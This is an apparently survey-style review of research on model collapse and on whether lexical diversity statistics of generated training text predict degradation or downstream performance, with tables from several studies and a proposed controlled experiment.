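Srivastava measured held-out perplexity on Jane Austen's *Persuasion*. In each of nine rounds, GPT-2 continued 256 short passages from five other books and then trained on its continuations. Srivastava varied temperature and top-p between runs, but used one fixed sampler to generate the evaluation text from every model, so differences in that text reflect the models themselves. Most runs had five random seeds.

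The table compares text from the last generation with text from the original model. The two texts in each pair are the same length, between about 48,000 and 70,000 words.

| Sampling of training text | Distinct words | Collision entropy (bits) | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | −95% | −1.50 | 11.6 times worse |
| Temperature 0.9 | −87% | −0.89 | 7.8 times worse |
| Temperature 1.0 | −43% | +0.94 | 3.8 times worse |
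| Temperature 1.1 | +85% | +4.87 | 8.1 times worse |
| Temperature 1.5 | +248% | +7.25 | 109.8 times worse |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.8 | −95% | −1.22 | 22.4 times worse |

Perplexity got worse in every row, but the changes in diversity ranged from large losses to large gains. A low temperature removes rare words from the next training set. A high temperature makes improbable words more common than the model predicts, and the next model learns these inflated frequencies. Both kinds of drift damage the model, so neither a fall nor a rise in diversity shows that the model is sound.

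A smaller loss of collision entropy sometimes came with more damage. With a top-p of 0.6, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.18 reduced the entropy loss from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, but perplexity rose from 11.6 times to 37.3 times its original value.

Each measure also switches from loss to gain at a different temperature. Min-entropy, which depends only on the most common word, switched at about 0.93, collision entropy at 0.96, Shannon entropy at 1.00 and richness at 1.04. Between 0.93 and 1.04, the text therefore had fewer distinct words, but its most common word made up a smaller share of it. A preplanned repeat with five new seeds gave the same order. The range varies between models, and was 0.88 to 0.96 when Srivastava trained GPT-2 by adjusting only a small set of added weights instead of all its weights.

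Plain sampling (temperature 1, no truncation) falls within this range for the fully trained GPT-2. In samples of 13,000 words, the number of distinct words fell by 24% while collision entropy rose by 0.91 bits. The rise came almost entirely from function words. *The* dropped from 4.9% of the text to 1.8%, and the ten most common words in the original text accounted for all of the fall in the chance that two random words match.

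When Srivastava removed the fifty most common words from both texts, every entropy measure fell instead, with richness down by 0.97 bits and collision entropy by 0.39 bits. The remaining vocabulary had therefore become smaller and more concentrated, which the overall figure did not show. A shortage of function words may also be a sign of broken grammar, but word counts cannot show whether it is.

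Phrase ratios gave almost no indication of the damage. At a temperature of 1, distinct-2 rose by 0.024, distinct-3 rose by 0.008, and the repeated 4-gram share did not change to three decimal places. The direction of these small changes varied across seeds. The ratios did respond at other temperatures, with distinct-2 falling by 0.485 at 0.9 and rising by 0.335 at 1.1. A temperature of 1 happens to be almost exactly where the ratios switch from falling to rising.

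Phrases became more concentrated, while single words became less so. Min-entropy rose by 0.93 bits for single words, so the share of the most common word roughly halved. It fell by 0.83 bits for three-word phrases, so the most common phrase took up about 1.8 times its original share. Loops of a single repeated word can increase that share without much effect on distinct-3, because they make up only a small part of the text.

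### Window length

The experiments disagree partly because their ratios cover different amounts of text. Guo and colleagues' type-token ratio covers the whole collection, so it falls when words disappear. Liu's ratio covers 100 words at a time, and most repetition in so short a stretch involves function words. If *the* becomes rarer, Liu's ratio rises even if thousands of other words have disappeared.

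In the text from Srivastava's plain-sampling runs, the 100-word ratio rises while the total vocabulary shrinks, so Liu's result is compatible with a loss of vocabulary over the whole collection. A value of 0.98 also isn't clearly a good sign, because it allows only about two repeated words in every hundred, whereas *the* alone normally appears about five times.

### Truncation

Srivastava compared training on untruncated samples with training on samples truncated at a top-p of 0.8, in ten settings that included German, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese models. In every setting, the truncated runs ended with lower entropy than the untruncated ones, whatever order of entropy was used. Held-out perplexity also usually worsened more with truncation. It rose by a factor of 2.5 to 48 in the truncated runs and by at most 4.7 in the untruncated ones.

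One of these settings, with English GPT-2, shows how standard metrics respond.

| Statistic | Original model | After training with top-p 0.8 | After training without truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.086 | 0.006 | 0.048 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Collision entropy (bits) | 6.86 | 5.65 | 7.46 |
| MAUVE | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

All five statistics show a severe loss of diversity with truncation. Without it, distinct-1 and MAUVE still fall clearly, but distinct-2 barely changes, and self-BLEU and collision entropy suggest more variety. Guo and colleagues truncated their samples on every task, which helps explain why their word and phrase measures mostly fell together.

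However, the truncated and untruncated runs consistently moved in opposite directions in only three of the ten settings, where every truncated run lost collision entropy and every untruncated run gained it. In several others, the collision entropy of the untruncated runs hardly changed.

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) had already found that the change in n-gram diversity depends on the decoding method. As Srivastava reports, their GPT-2 models gained n-gram diversity under plain sampling, while perplexity worsened. The models lost n-gram diversity under all five other decoding methods they tried.

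Truncated training can also make a model more confident as it gets worse. In an earlier run of the English comparison, Srivastava measured GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word in human text as an effective number of options. With a top-p of 0.8, this number fell from 26.3 to 2.4, while perplexity on the actual next words rose from 50 to 2,189. A similar growth in confidence may explain the falling perplexities in the OPT experiment and in Liu's, neither of which measured perplexity on unseen human text.

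### The repetition penalty

Collision entropy rose in one of Srivastava's ten settings, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which initially looked like an exception to the usual effect of truncation. The cause was a repetition penalty of 1.1 in the model's defaults, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared in the text. Srivastava had applied it both when generating training text and when measuring the results, and then repeated the runs with it switched off. The table gives changes over nine rounds, with diversity measured on samples of 13,000 words.

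| Sampling of training text | Distinct words | Collision entropy (bits) | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.8, with penalty | −59% | +0.47 | 21.8 times worse |
| Top-p 0.8, no penalty | −86% | −1.18 | 10.8 times worse |
| No truncation, with penalty | +36% | +2.35 | 3.4 times worse |
| No truncation, no penalty | −26% | +0.02 | 1.5 times worse |

Removing the penalty reversed the trend in collision entropy in the truncated runs and the trend in richness in the untruncated runs. This is probably because the penalty falls mainly on function words, which have nearly always appeared already. The next model then trains on text with too few of them, and the shortage grows. In both pairs of runs, the diversity measures looked better with the penalty, but held-out perplexity worsened more than without it.

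Liu's main experiment also used a penalty of 1.1, a temperature of 0.9, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 50 candidate tokens. The penalty could explain some of the rise in the type-token ratio, but it isn't necessary for a rise, because the 100-word ratio also rose in Srivastava's GPT-2 runs, which had no penalty. Liu tried other samplers in shorter runs of five generations. With untruncated sampling, the depth-zero features fell by about 11% on average instead of rising, and with tighter truncation nearly all features declined. Training on generated text therefore doesn't always increase connectives and hedges. None of these comparisons changed the penalty alone, so its share of the effect is unknown.

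Srivastava describes an experiment by Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han (*Break Step*, 2026) in which vocabulary collapsed rapidly because the software reused the same random draws in every generation. When they changed the seeds, the rapid loss disappeared.

### Diversity statistics as an early warning

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, list the over-concentration of n-grams among the practical signals of collapse. The early-warning measure they propose is based on meaning instead. It turns each sentence into a vector, places the vectors side by side in a matrix M, and computes

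log det(MMᵀ)

The determinant is large when the vectors spread out in many directions. If a model gives nearly the same answer to different questions, the vectors fill fewer directions and the determinant shrinks towards zero. Like a vocabulary count, it depends on sample size, so the method subtracts m log n, where m is the number of dimensions and n the number of sentences. The method may miss narrowing phrasing, since in Guo and colleagues' results the average distance between sentence vectors hardly changed while the phrasing narrowed. But the determinant responds more strongly than an average distance to the loss of a single direction, so it may detect changes that the average misses.

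Srivastava tested word and phrase statistics as warnings of model degradation, using 660 text collections from 16 experimental settings. Srivastava counted a model as degraded once its perplexity on *Persuasion* had at least doubled. Each statistic's score is the probability that a random degraded collection ranks above a random non-degraded one, averaged over the settings with both kinds. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

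The absolute change in richness scored 0.970. The signed change scored 0.818, and the signed change in collision entropy scored 0.650. In English runs at a temperature of 2, a rule based on falling richness scored zero because the degraded models had gained words.

A score of 0.970 is weaker evidence of a reliable detector than it sounds, because the number of training rounds alone, without any text, scored 0.908. In most settings the models started out intact and got worse with each round, so almost any measure that grows over time scores well.

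A test on Pythia-160m avoided part of this problem by comparing only final models, trained the same way on text sampled with three different decoding settings. The size of the change in richness scored 0.944, ranking all 30 pairs from different settings correctly but only 4 of the 6 pairs from the same setting. This measure may therefore be better at detecting how the training text was sampled than at detecting damage.

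Srivastava also tried simple alarm rules on 15 GPT-2 models. Five trained on their own output at a temperature of 1, five trained on human text for the same number of steps, and five did not train. The size rule goes off when richness or min-entropy changes by more than one bit. The combined rule goes off in those cases and also when the two measures move in opposite directions by more than 0.2 bits each, as they do with plain sampling.

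| Training | Perplexity doubled | Size rule went off | Combined rule went off |
|---|---|---|---|
| On own output | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| On human text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| None | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The size rule failed to flag two degraded models, and the combined rule wrongly flagged every model trained on human text. In three other runs on human text, held-out perplexity improved to 0.60 times its original value while richness fell by 0.64 bits, a loss of about 36% of distinct words. Self-training with plain sampling lost only 24%, although the measurement settings differed slightly. GPT-2 was adapting from general web text to a handful of books, so some narrowing of its vocabulary was normal.

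Liu ran a similar check by training GPT-2 on fresh human web text and found no relation between a feature's structural depth and how much it changed. Less changed in this check, possibly because the web text was closer to GPT-2's original training data. Some features still changed, and the fastest-growing one rose by 0.046 per round on a logarithmic scale, which would compound to 58% over ten rounds.

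In the 75 runs of Srivastava's original grid, the combined rule typically triggered one round before perplexity doubled. All 75 models eventually degraded, so these runs provide no data on false alarms. A rule based only on a one-bit fall in collision entropy triggered in 33 runs, typically one round too late. A large change in the repeated 4-gram share came one round before perplexity doubled, but it occurred in only 40 runs.

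Whether a model counts as damaged also depends on the book used to test it. By the doubling criterion, 12 of the 15 final Pythia models had degraded when Srivastava tested them on *Persuasion*, 11 on *Sense and Sensibility* and all 15 on *Moby Dick*.

### Larger models and fresh human text

Closed-loop experiments on small models can show that an effect is possible and help isolate its cause. One setting where held-out perplexity gets 3.8 times worse while distinct-3 stays flat is enough to rule out distinct-3 as a general measure of damage. These experiments are much weaker evidence of how fast current models would lose variety, because the largest model in the three experiments has 2.8 billion parameters and developers normally train on mixtures that still contain a lot of human text.

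Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten rounds. Each round started again from the base model and used 50,000 generated passages. In LLaMA-2's text, irregular verb forms declined by 43%. The rarest quarter of 50 sentence constructions kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. The loss of rare forms is therefore not confined to very small models.

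COGS tests whether a model can interpret familiar words and structures in new combinations. LLaMA-2's accuracy on it rose from 34% to 39% over the first three rounds, then fell to 21% by the tenth. Verb forms became more regular throughout, so the early losses of variety accompanied better results on this test.

Researchers also use the same label for opposite changes in the slope of word frequencies. A lower Zipf exponent on its own suggests less concentration, but Guo, Wu and Yiu interpret a fall from 1.07 to 0.82 in LLaMA-2 as distributional narrowing. Massaro, by contrast, found a steeper slope for model text than for human text.

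Filtering also had a different effect here than the acceptability filter had in the OPT experiment. A larger model scored each passage on whether questions could be answered from it, whether it was consistent, and whether it could be summarised faithfully. After ten rounds of keeping the best 70%, COGS accuracy was 41% and the Zipf exponent was 0.97. This task-based filter preserved the link between sentence form and meaning, but keeping a random 70% did not. The task-based and acceptability filters both score texts one at a time, so selecting texts individually does not always speed up collapse. The result may depend on what the score rewards, though the two experiments also used different models, tasks and measures.

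The evidence on fresh human text is mixed because researchers measured different outcomes. In the OPT experiment, adding human text did little for diversity. In Srivastava's runs with a top-p of 0.95, held-out perplexity rose from 50 to 82 when 10% real text was added, and to 437 without it. The run with real text also trained for more steps, so the source of the data was not the only difference between the two runs.

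Srivastava then added human text in only one round, as about a quarter of that round's training data. Without it, final perplexity was 30.7 times worse than the original model's. Adding it in round one reduced this to 18.1 times, and adding it in round eight reduced it to 2.3 times. However, the added text was the second half of the novel whose first half served as the test. When Srivastava used the King James Bible instead, adding it in round one left the typical model 15% worse than a comparison run without it. Adding it in round eight reduced perplexity to 19% of the comparison run's, compared with 3% when the added text came from the test novel. Some of the apparent recovery therefore came from learning that particular book.

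The text that starts the loop may also matter. *Recursive training loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) studies how properties of training data affect the drift of generated text, and Srivastava cites it for a link between that drift and lexical diversity. Results from five books or 32 essay-like prompts may not carry over to a broad collection of web text. Guo and colleagues considered an experiment under realistic web conditions but concluded that it was impossible, because they had no usable collection of generated text that people had posted online and no method could reliably estimate how much of the web is synthetic.

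## Whether diversity scores of training data predict model performance

Developers more often add text from another model to human-written text and train once. Several studies have scored the diversity of such training data and then measured the performance of models trained on it.

### Synthetic textbooks in the training mix

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, trained small models from scratch on five mixtures of human and generated text, each with 8.4 billion tokens. The human text came from Dolma, an open collection of mostly web pages that also includes code, Reddit posts, scientific papers and books. The generated text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and other educational writing generated by Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.

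The table gives results for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Held-out perplexity is averaged over 22 kinds of human text, and accuracy over seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

| Synthetic share | Held-out perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.4 | 41.7% |
| 25% | 22.3 | 40.7% |
| 50% | 23.9 | 41.6% |
| 75% | 27.0 | 41.2% |
| 100% | 49.3 | 40.3% |

About four fifths of the rise in perplexity comes in the last step, when the remaining human text is removed. A second model, OLMo with 237 million parameters, predicted three of seven test collections slightly better when trained on 25% synthetic text than on none.

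Because the total is fixed, each synthetic token replaces a human one. At a synthetic share of 75%, only 2.1 billion human tokens remain, and the model would probably do worse whatever text replaced the rest. Training on those 2.1 billion tokens alone would show whether the synthetic text harms performance or is just less useful than the human text it replaced.

Accuracy hardly changed while perplexity more than doubled. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 46.3% with purely synthetic training, which makes sense for a model trained on textbooks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 61.0% to 54.5%. Models this small score close to chance on several of the tests, so accuracy had little room to fall.

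### Over-concentrated n-grams

To explain the damage, Zhu and colleagues compared the n-grams in a million texts from each collection. Certain bigrams were more frequent in the synthetic text. They then used a hash function to assign every word and bigram to one of 10,000 buckets and counted how much of the text fell into each. Hashing avoids storing millions of distinct bigrams, but unrelated phrases end up in the same bucket. Human text was spread over many buckets, while synthetic text was concentrated in a few.

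The evidence for this concentration is a set of graphs without a summary statistic such as collision entropy, so the size of the concentration is hard to compare with results from other studies. The cause is also uncertain, because the frequency of function words depends on genre. Textbooks explain things in full sentences, while Dolma also contains code, lists and forum posts, so human-written textbooks might also look concentrated compared with Dolma.

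The same doubt applies to another comparison in the paper. Llama-3-8B gave nearly all the synthetic texts a perplexity below 14, while the human texts ranged to over 100. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the synthetic text lacks the unusual material in human writing. Some of that material is valuable and some is probably junk, and perplexity does not distinguish between them.

Results for individual kinds of text also point to genre as an explanation. On biomedical papers, GPT-2's perplexity was 1.5 times as high after purely synthetic training as after training on human text. The factor was 1.6 on mathematics, 2.8 on company emails, 3.0 on YouTube subtitles, and 4.2 on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. A model trained only on textbooks will predict emails badly even if the textbooks never repeat a phrase. The experiment shows that this synthetic collection cannot replace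 a broad human one, but it does not isolate n-gram concentration as the reason.

### Attempts to repair the data by selection

If the wrong n-grams were the problem, choosing synthetic texts with more human-like n-grams might help. Zhu and colleagues tried this with a method called DSIR, which estimates how common each n-gram is in the human and synthetic collections. It weights each synthetic text by its probability under the human estimate divided by its probability under the synthetic one, then samples texts according to these weights.

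The table shows OLMo's held-out perplexity on web pages and Wikipedia articles after training on different selections of data, including one that filters each text by its perplexity.

| Training text | Web pages | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 124 | 187 |
| Synthetic, unselected | 410 | 1,606 |
| DSIR, 10 million texts | 405 | 1,757 |
| DSIR, 1 million texts | 458 | 1,310 |
| Perplexity filter, 1 million texts | 287 | 738 |

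At both sizes, selection by n-grams improved perplexity on three of the seven test collections and worsened it on the other four. Zhu and colleagues conclude that data selection cannot correct the mismatch, which is a little too strong, because the perplexity filter improved results on all seven. The model trained on the filtered text also processed more tokens, 13.7 billion compared with 8.4 billion, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement. That model's perplexity was still far above that of the model trained on human text.

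Data selection has limits because it can change the proportions of texts in a collection but cannot add texts that are missing from it. For example, reweighting a set of textbooks will not produce company emails.

### Coverage of maths problems

Fine-tuning a model takes much less compute than training one from scratch, so researchers can repeat it on many datasets and correlate a diversity score with the results. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* does this with seven synthetic versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

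GPT-4.1 wrote variants of human-written "seed" problems for each version of the training set, and GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. The narrowest version used about 7 seeds with 999 variants each, and the broadest used about 740 seeds with 9 variants each. All seven versions had roughly the same number of problems. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each version and tested it on human-written GSM8K problems.

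Both of the paper's scores turn texts into vectors and compare them with a reference collection. Let a be the average distance from a text to its nearest reference text. Let w be the smallest average distance that the texts would have to move to reproduce the whole reference collection, and κ the average distance between two random reference texts. Then

fidelity = exp(−a/κ)

diversity = exp(−(w − a)/κ)

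Suppose half of the reference texts lie at position 0 on a line and half at position 10, so κ is 5. If all the texts under test lie at 0, each matches a reference text perfectly and fidelity is 1. But half of them would have to move 10 units to cover position 10, so w is 5 and diversity is 0.37.

Diversity had a linear correlation of 0.973 with accuracy on the test problems. Fidelity had a correlation of −0.67, which was not statistically significant. But with only seven datasets, the true correlation for fidelity could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.95 to 0.17, so the result doesn't show that fidelity is irrelevant.

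The 0.973 correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. The number of seeds rises at every step of the series, so any quantity that rises with it will correlate strongly with accuracy. This includes the number of human-written problems, because each version includes the seeds themselves. The reference collection also contains a variant of every GSM8K training problem, so a high diversity score means good coverage of the kinds of problem in the test, which is more specific than variety in general.

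The experiment is still good evidence that a wider range of problems helps when the number of examples stays about the same. It provides little evidence about n-gram statistics, because the score compares vectors, not words. It also doesn't show that generated text is inherently worse, since training on the fully synthetic reference collection gave better accuracy than training on the original GSM8K problems, possibly because a much stronger model had written the solutions.

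### Varied instructions and varied responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, compared several surface statistics on many more datasets. They collected 117,000 instructions from public sources and had one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write all the responses to keep their quality similar. They then selected sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples from this pool, with different amounts of variety.

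At each size there were six series, usually of seven datasets. Each series varied the range of topics, descriptive tags or tokens in either the instructions or the responses. For tokens, Li and colleagues counted only those that occurred between 10 and 500 times in the pool. This excludes most function words, which are too common, and many names and typing errors, which are too rare.

Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on each dataset. A judge model compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, and a score of 50 meant the two were equally good. The table gives the fitted change in score from the least to the most varied dataset in a series.

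| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags in instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics in responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

A wider range of tokens in the responses improved model performance, but a wider range in the instructions reduced it. A single diversity score for a whole dataset would mix these opposite effects.

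Li and colleagues also correlated standard statistics with the scores of all the models trained on 10,000 examples, which covered about 42 datasets. Of the instruction statistics, self-BLEU had the strongest correlation, at 0.42. They interpret this as a benefit of varied instructions. Higher self-BLEU normally means more overlap, so they appear to have reversed the sign. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18% of the variance in scores.

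Among the response statistics, average length had the strongest correlation with model performance, at 0.73, followed by token entropy at 0.58. The entropy of the instructions had almost no correlation, at 0.04. Longer responses tend to have more distinct tokens, so token variety could just reflect length. A model trained on long responses will probably write long answers, which judge models may favour.

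To check whether length explained the result, Li and colleagues repeated the response-token series with all average lengths held close to 500 tokens. Model scores still rose with token variety. Because it rules out length, the strongest rival predictor, this experiment is among the closest here to a causal test of surface variety.

The result depended on the unit of counting. Selecting responses by whole words instead of the model's own word pieces showed no clear positive relationship between diversity and performance. The proposed explanation is that word pieces match the units the model learns from. But if varied wording itself were the cause, selecting by whole words should have shown at least a weak relationship too.

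Two other confounders remain. First, the model that wrote the responses also served as the judge, and it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. However, scores from GPT-4o and another judge showed similar trends, and scores also rose on MMLU and LiveBench, two benchmarks without a judge model. Second, the datasets with few distinct tokens may also cover less knowledge. To build them, the selection method first discards the examples with the most tokens that appear in no other example, and these are likely to be on specialised subjects.

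### Distinct-5 in question answering and story completion

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, used distinct-5, the share of five-word phrases that are distinct, as their main diversity score. They generated seven datasets at different levels of diversity for each of two tasks, answering questions about long stories and completing short ones.

For question answering, they lowered diversity by replacing some questions about a story with paraphrases of others. For story completion, they gave the generating model a shorter list of topics. Every question-answering dataset had 32,291 examples, and every story dataset had 30,000. They fine-tuned three models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters and measured test loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out human-written examples.

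In both tasks, test loss fell as distinct-5 rose. This supports using distinct-5 to predict test loss across otherwise similar datasets. It doesn't show that repeated phrases caused the higher losses, because the low-diversity datasets also contained less information. A model learns less about a story from five versions of one question than from five different questions, even if every version uses new words.

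Distinct-5 did not predict whether generated or human data would train the better model. Every model trained on generated data had a higher test loss than the same model trained on a similar number of real examples, even when the generated data had the higher distinct-5. A likely reason is the mismatch between generated and real data, measured by D, which appears in the formulas for perplexity. For stories, D grew from 2.45 in the least diverse dataset to 3.02 in the most diverse. For questions, it was tiny in every dataset, at 0.006 to 0.011.

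Within the story series, this confounder works against the main finding, because a larger mismatch should raise test loss. Loss fell instead, so the benefit of a wider range of topics may be greater than the measured drop in loss. The benefit may have a limit, however. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* reports that when labelled data are scarce, adding moderately diverse generated text improves results, but adding highly diverse text worsens them.

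### Toxicity detection

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relationship between surface variety and performance. One task was to detect harmful requests, such as a question about which houses are easiest to rob. The researchers fine-tuned a model on different synthetic datasets and correlated several diversity scores of the datasets with the model's success at detection.

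| Diversity score of the training data | Correlation with detection |
|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | −0.58 |
| Distinct-2 | −0.33 |
| Distinct-2 of part-of-speech sequences | −0.66 |
| Bigram entropy | +0.57 |
| Feature activation coverage | +0.93 |

Self-BLEU had a weak positive correlation with model performance, so models trained on datasets with more overlap between texts did slightly better, if anything. Scores based on the spread of text vectors had weak and inconsistent correlations with performance.

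The paper's explanation is that new words and sentence patterns are mostly noise for a classifier and can dilute the signs of a harmful request. Bigram entropy rises when a dataset uses its phrases more evenly. The paper takes its positive correlation with performance as a sign that balanced use of common phrases matters more than novelty.

Differences in the amount of text could produce a similar pattern. A larger dataset normally has a lower distinct-1, a somewhat lower distinct-2 and a higher bigram entropy, and it also tends to train a better classifier. The part-of-speech score is especially sensitive to dataset size because a few dozen labels allow at most a couple of thousand different pairs, so in a large dataset the ratio mainly reflects length. These correlations would need to be recomputed on equal amounts of text before they could count as evidence that varied wording is harmful.

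The best predictor in the table, feature activation coverage, is based on a model's internal activity rather than on word counts. A sparse autoencoder, which is a type of neural network, breaks this activity into many separate features. One feature, for instance, responds to questions about robbery and burglary, and another to requests for help with cheating in a test. A language model labels which features are relevant to the task. Coverage is the share of the relevant features found in a large reference collection that also occur in the training data.

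The evidence includes an experiment as well as a correlation. The researchers generated examples for 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the features missing from a dataset, keeping the number of new examples at 200 each time. Detection improved with each increase. Because the number of examples stayed the same, the gain came from their content.

They also varied the sampling temperature of the generating model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, the detection score was 46.7% at a temperature of 0.4, peaked at 49.1% at 0.8 and fell to 46.4% at 1.2. With GPT-4o mini, the score hardly changed, staying between 44.6% and 45.0%.

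Measuring coverage requires a reference collection for the task and a judgement about which features matter, so coverage is not a general measure of how varied a text is. On school maths and programming problems, data generated to fill missing features raised three models' scores by at most about 1.5 percentage points. *Less is Enough* takes its features from a single layer of a model, but suggests that reasoning depends on activity across many layers.

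### Why the sign changes between tasks

Whether diversity scores predict performance depends partly on where the variety occurs. During instruction tuning, a model usually learns to predict only the tokens of the response, with the instruction as context, so it gets practice producing a rare token only when that token appears in a response. *From Macro to Micro* suggests that recurring patterns in instructions may even be useful, because they help a model learn which kind of request calls for which kind of answer.

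Whether diversity scores predict performance also depends on how performance is measured. Test loss on human text penalises missing words, so it favours training data with a broad vocabulary. A toxicity detector only has to output a label, so its training data does not need twenty ways of phrasing a threat if the ten most common are enough for it to recognise nearly all threats.

When a classifier has little training data, extra words can harm it by creating false clues. Suppose half of the training requests are toxic and a certain word has nothing to do with toxicity. The chance that the word appears only in toxic requests is 50% if it occurs in one request, but 1 in 1,024 if it occurs in ten. A dataset full of words that occur once therefore contains many accidental associations, which a model can easily mistake for signs of toxicity. This is a serious risk in *Less is Enough*, where the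 training set had only about 200 toxic examples.

Distinct-n also rises whether the new words come from new subjects, rephrasing or errors. New subjects usually improve model performance, rephrasing may or may not, and errors usually hurt it. In the story datasets, distinct-5 rose because the researchers added topics, so a higher score predicted better results. In datasets where most of the extra variety came from odd phrasing, a higher score would predict worse results.

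The scores with the highest correlations, 0.973 for maths and 0.93 for toxicity, both measure coverage of a reference collection chosen for the task. This gives them an advantage over n-gram counts because they contain information about the test, but it makes them less useful when developers don't know what a model will be asked to do.

### What a causal test would hold fixed

To find out whether concentrated wording itself harms a model, researchers would have to vary only the wording. The datasets would need the same number of examples, total number of tokens, distribution of lengths, subjects, genre, accuracy and share of human text. The same model would have to write all the generated parts, and training would have to run for the same number of steps.

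School maths would be a convenient place to start, because a program can check the answers. Researchers could choose either 100 or 1,000 different problems and fill up each dataset to the same size with repeated problems. For each set of problems, one version would explain every solution in the same stock phrases, and the other would explain the same steps in varied wording. This gives four datasets:

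- few problems, stock phrases
- few problems, varied wording
- many problems, stock phrases
- many problems, varied wording

If the models trained on stock phrases did worse with both sets of problems, concentrated wording would itself be harmful. If only the number of problems mattered, n-gram concentration would be at most a sign that content is missing. Varied wording might also help only when there are few problems, by making the repeats less alike. Each condition would need several training runs with different random seeds to separate the effect from chance.

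The test should measure held-out perplexity as well as accuracy on maths problems, because a model could learn to solve the problems well from stock phrases and still become worse at predicting ordinary prose. Perplexity on human explanations of maths and on other human text would show whether the narrowing had spread beyond the task.

For training from scratch, the most useful addition to the mixture experiment would be human textbooks. Comparing them with synthetic textbooks on the same subjects, cut to the same number of tokens, would keep genre constant. If models trained on the synthetic textbooks still predicted human text much worse, genre could no longer explain the gap. To isolate n-gram concentration, researchers would then have to compare synthetic textbooks that differ in phrasing but cover the same material with equal accuracy.

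## Comparisons of released models with human text and with their base models

Comparing a released model's text with human text, or with another model's, shows how varied it is but rarely shows why, because training data, post-training and default settings all differ at once. The result also depends on which human text is used as the reference.

### Large mixed collections

Massaro's comparison of two collections of 8 million tokens covers the most text. The table adds figures for two- and three-word phrases to those given earlier for single words and four-word phrases.

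| Phrase length | Distinct share, human | Distinct share, model | Slope, human | Slope, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.015 | 0.006 | −1.59 | −1.97 |
| 2 words | 0.255 | 0.165 | −0.78 | −0.97 |
| 3 words | 0.656 | 0.473 | −0.39 | −0.58 |
| 4 words | 0.887 | 0.688 | −0.18 | −0.38 |

At every length, the model text has fewer distinct items and a steeper slope. For four-word phrases, the gap looks larger when measured by repetition, since the distinct share is 22% lower in the model text but the repeated share is 2.8 times as high.

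Massaro matched the collections only for size. The model text came from several models given a number of prompts, so some phrases may recur because the same subjects recur. Massaro also argues that fewer word sequences mean fewer ideas. This relies on the coarse assumption that different wording carries different meaning, and the paraphrase tests showed how often that assumption fails.

### Maths problems and essay feedback

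*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compares texts that models and people wrote for similar tasks. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote practice problems for 20 units of a school maths curriculum and comments on pupils' essays. The human texts were 1,477 problems from the curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 teachers. The researchers compared equal numbers of human and model texts for each unit or assignment, then repeated the comparison after masking details such as names, numbers and quotations.

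| Similarity (higher means less variety) | Maths, human | Maths, models | Feedback, human | Feedback, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 0.39 | 0.68–0.93 | 0.27 | 0.39–0.54 |
| Self-BLEU, masked | 0.60 | 0.75–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.53–0.65 |
| Text vectors | 0.35 | 0.49–0.74 | 0.25 | 0.31–0.37 |
| Text vectors, masked | 0.48 | 0.56–0.77 | 0.26 | 0.38–0.41 |

Without masking, the models' self-BLEU was 73–136% higher than the human score for maths and 45–98% higher for feedback. Masking reduced the excess to 25–56% for maths, partly because scores close to the maximum of 1 have little room to differ. For feedback, it raised the excess to 66–105%.

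Before comparing the texts, Tan and colleagues discarded model outputs that failed a quality check, such as unsolvable problems and inaccurate comments, and applied the same check to the human texts, so low-quality outputs do not explain the gap.

Some of the gap probably comes from how the texts were produced. The curriculum's writers wrote their problems as a set, while each model received the same description of a unit every time, without its earlier answers. The researchers also removed duplicates from the human problems, and the feedback comparison compares one model at a time with 61 teachers. A fairer test of a model as a writer would give it its previous problems, although teachers who each ask for one problem would still get the repetition that Tan and colleagues measured.

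The models' problems also covered a narrower range of tasks. Problems that required only a calculation made up 49% of the human set and 81% of the models' output, and less than 1% of the models' problems required pupils to analyse someone's reasoning.

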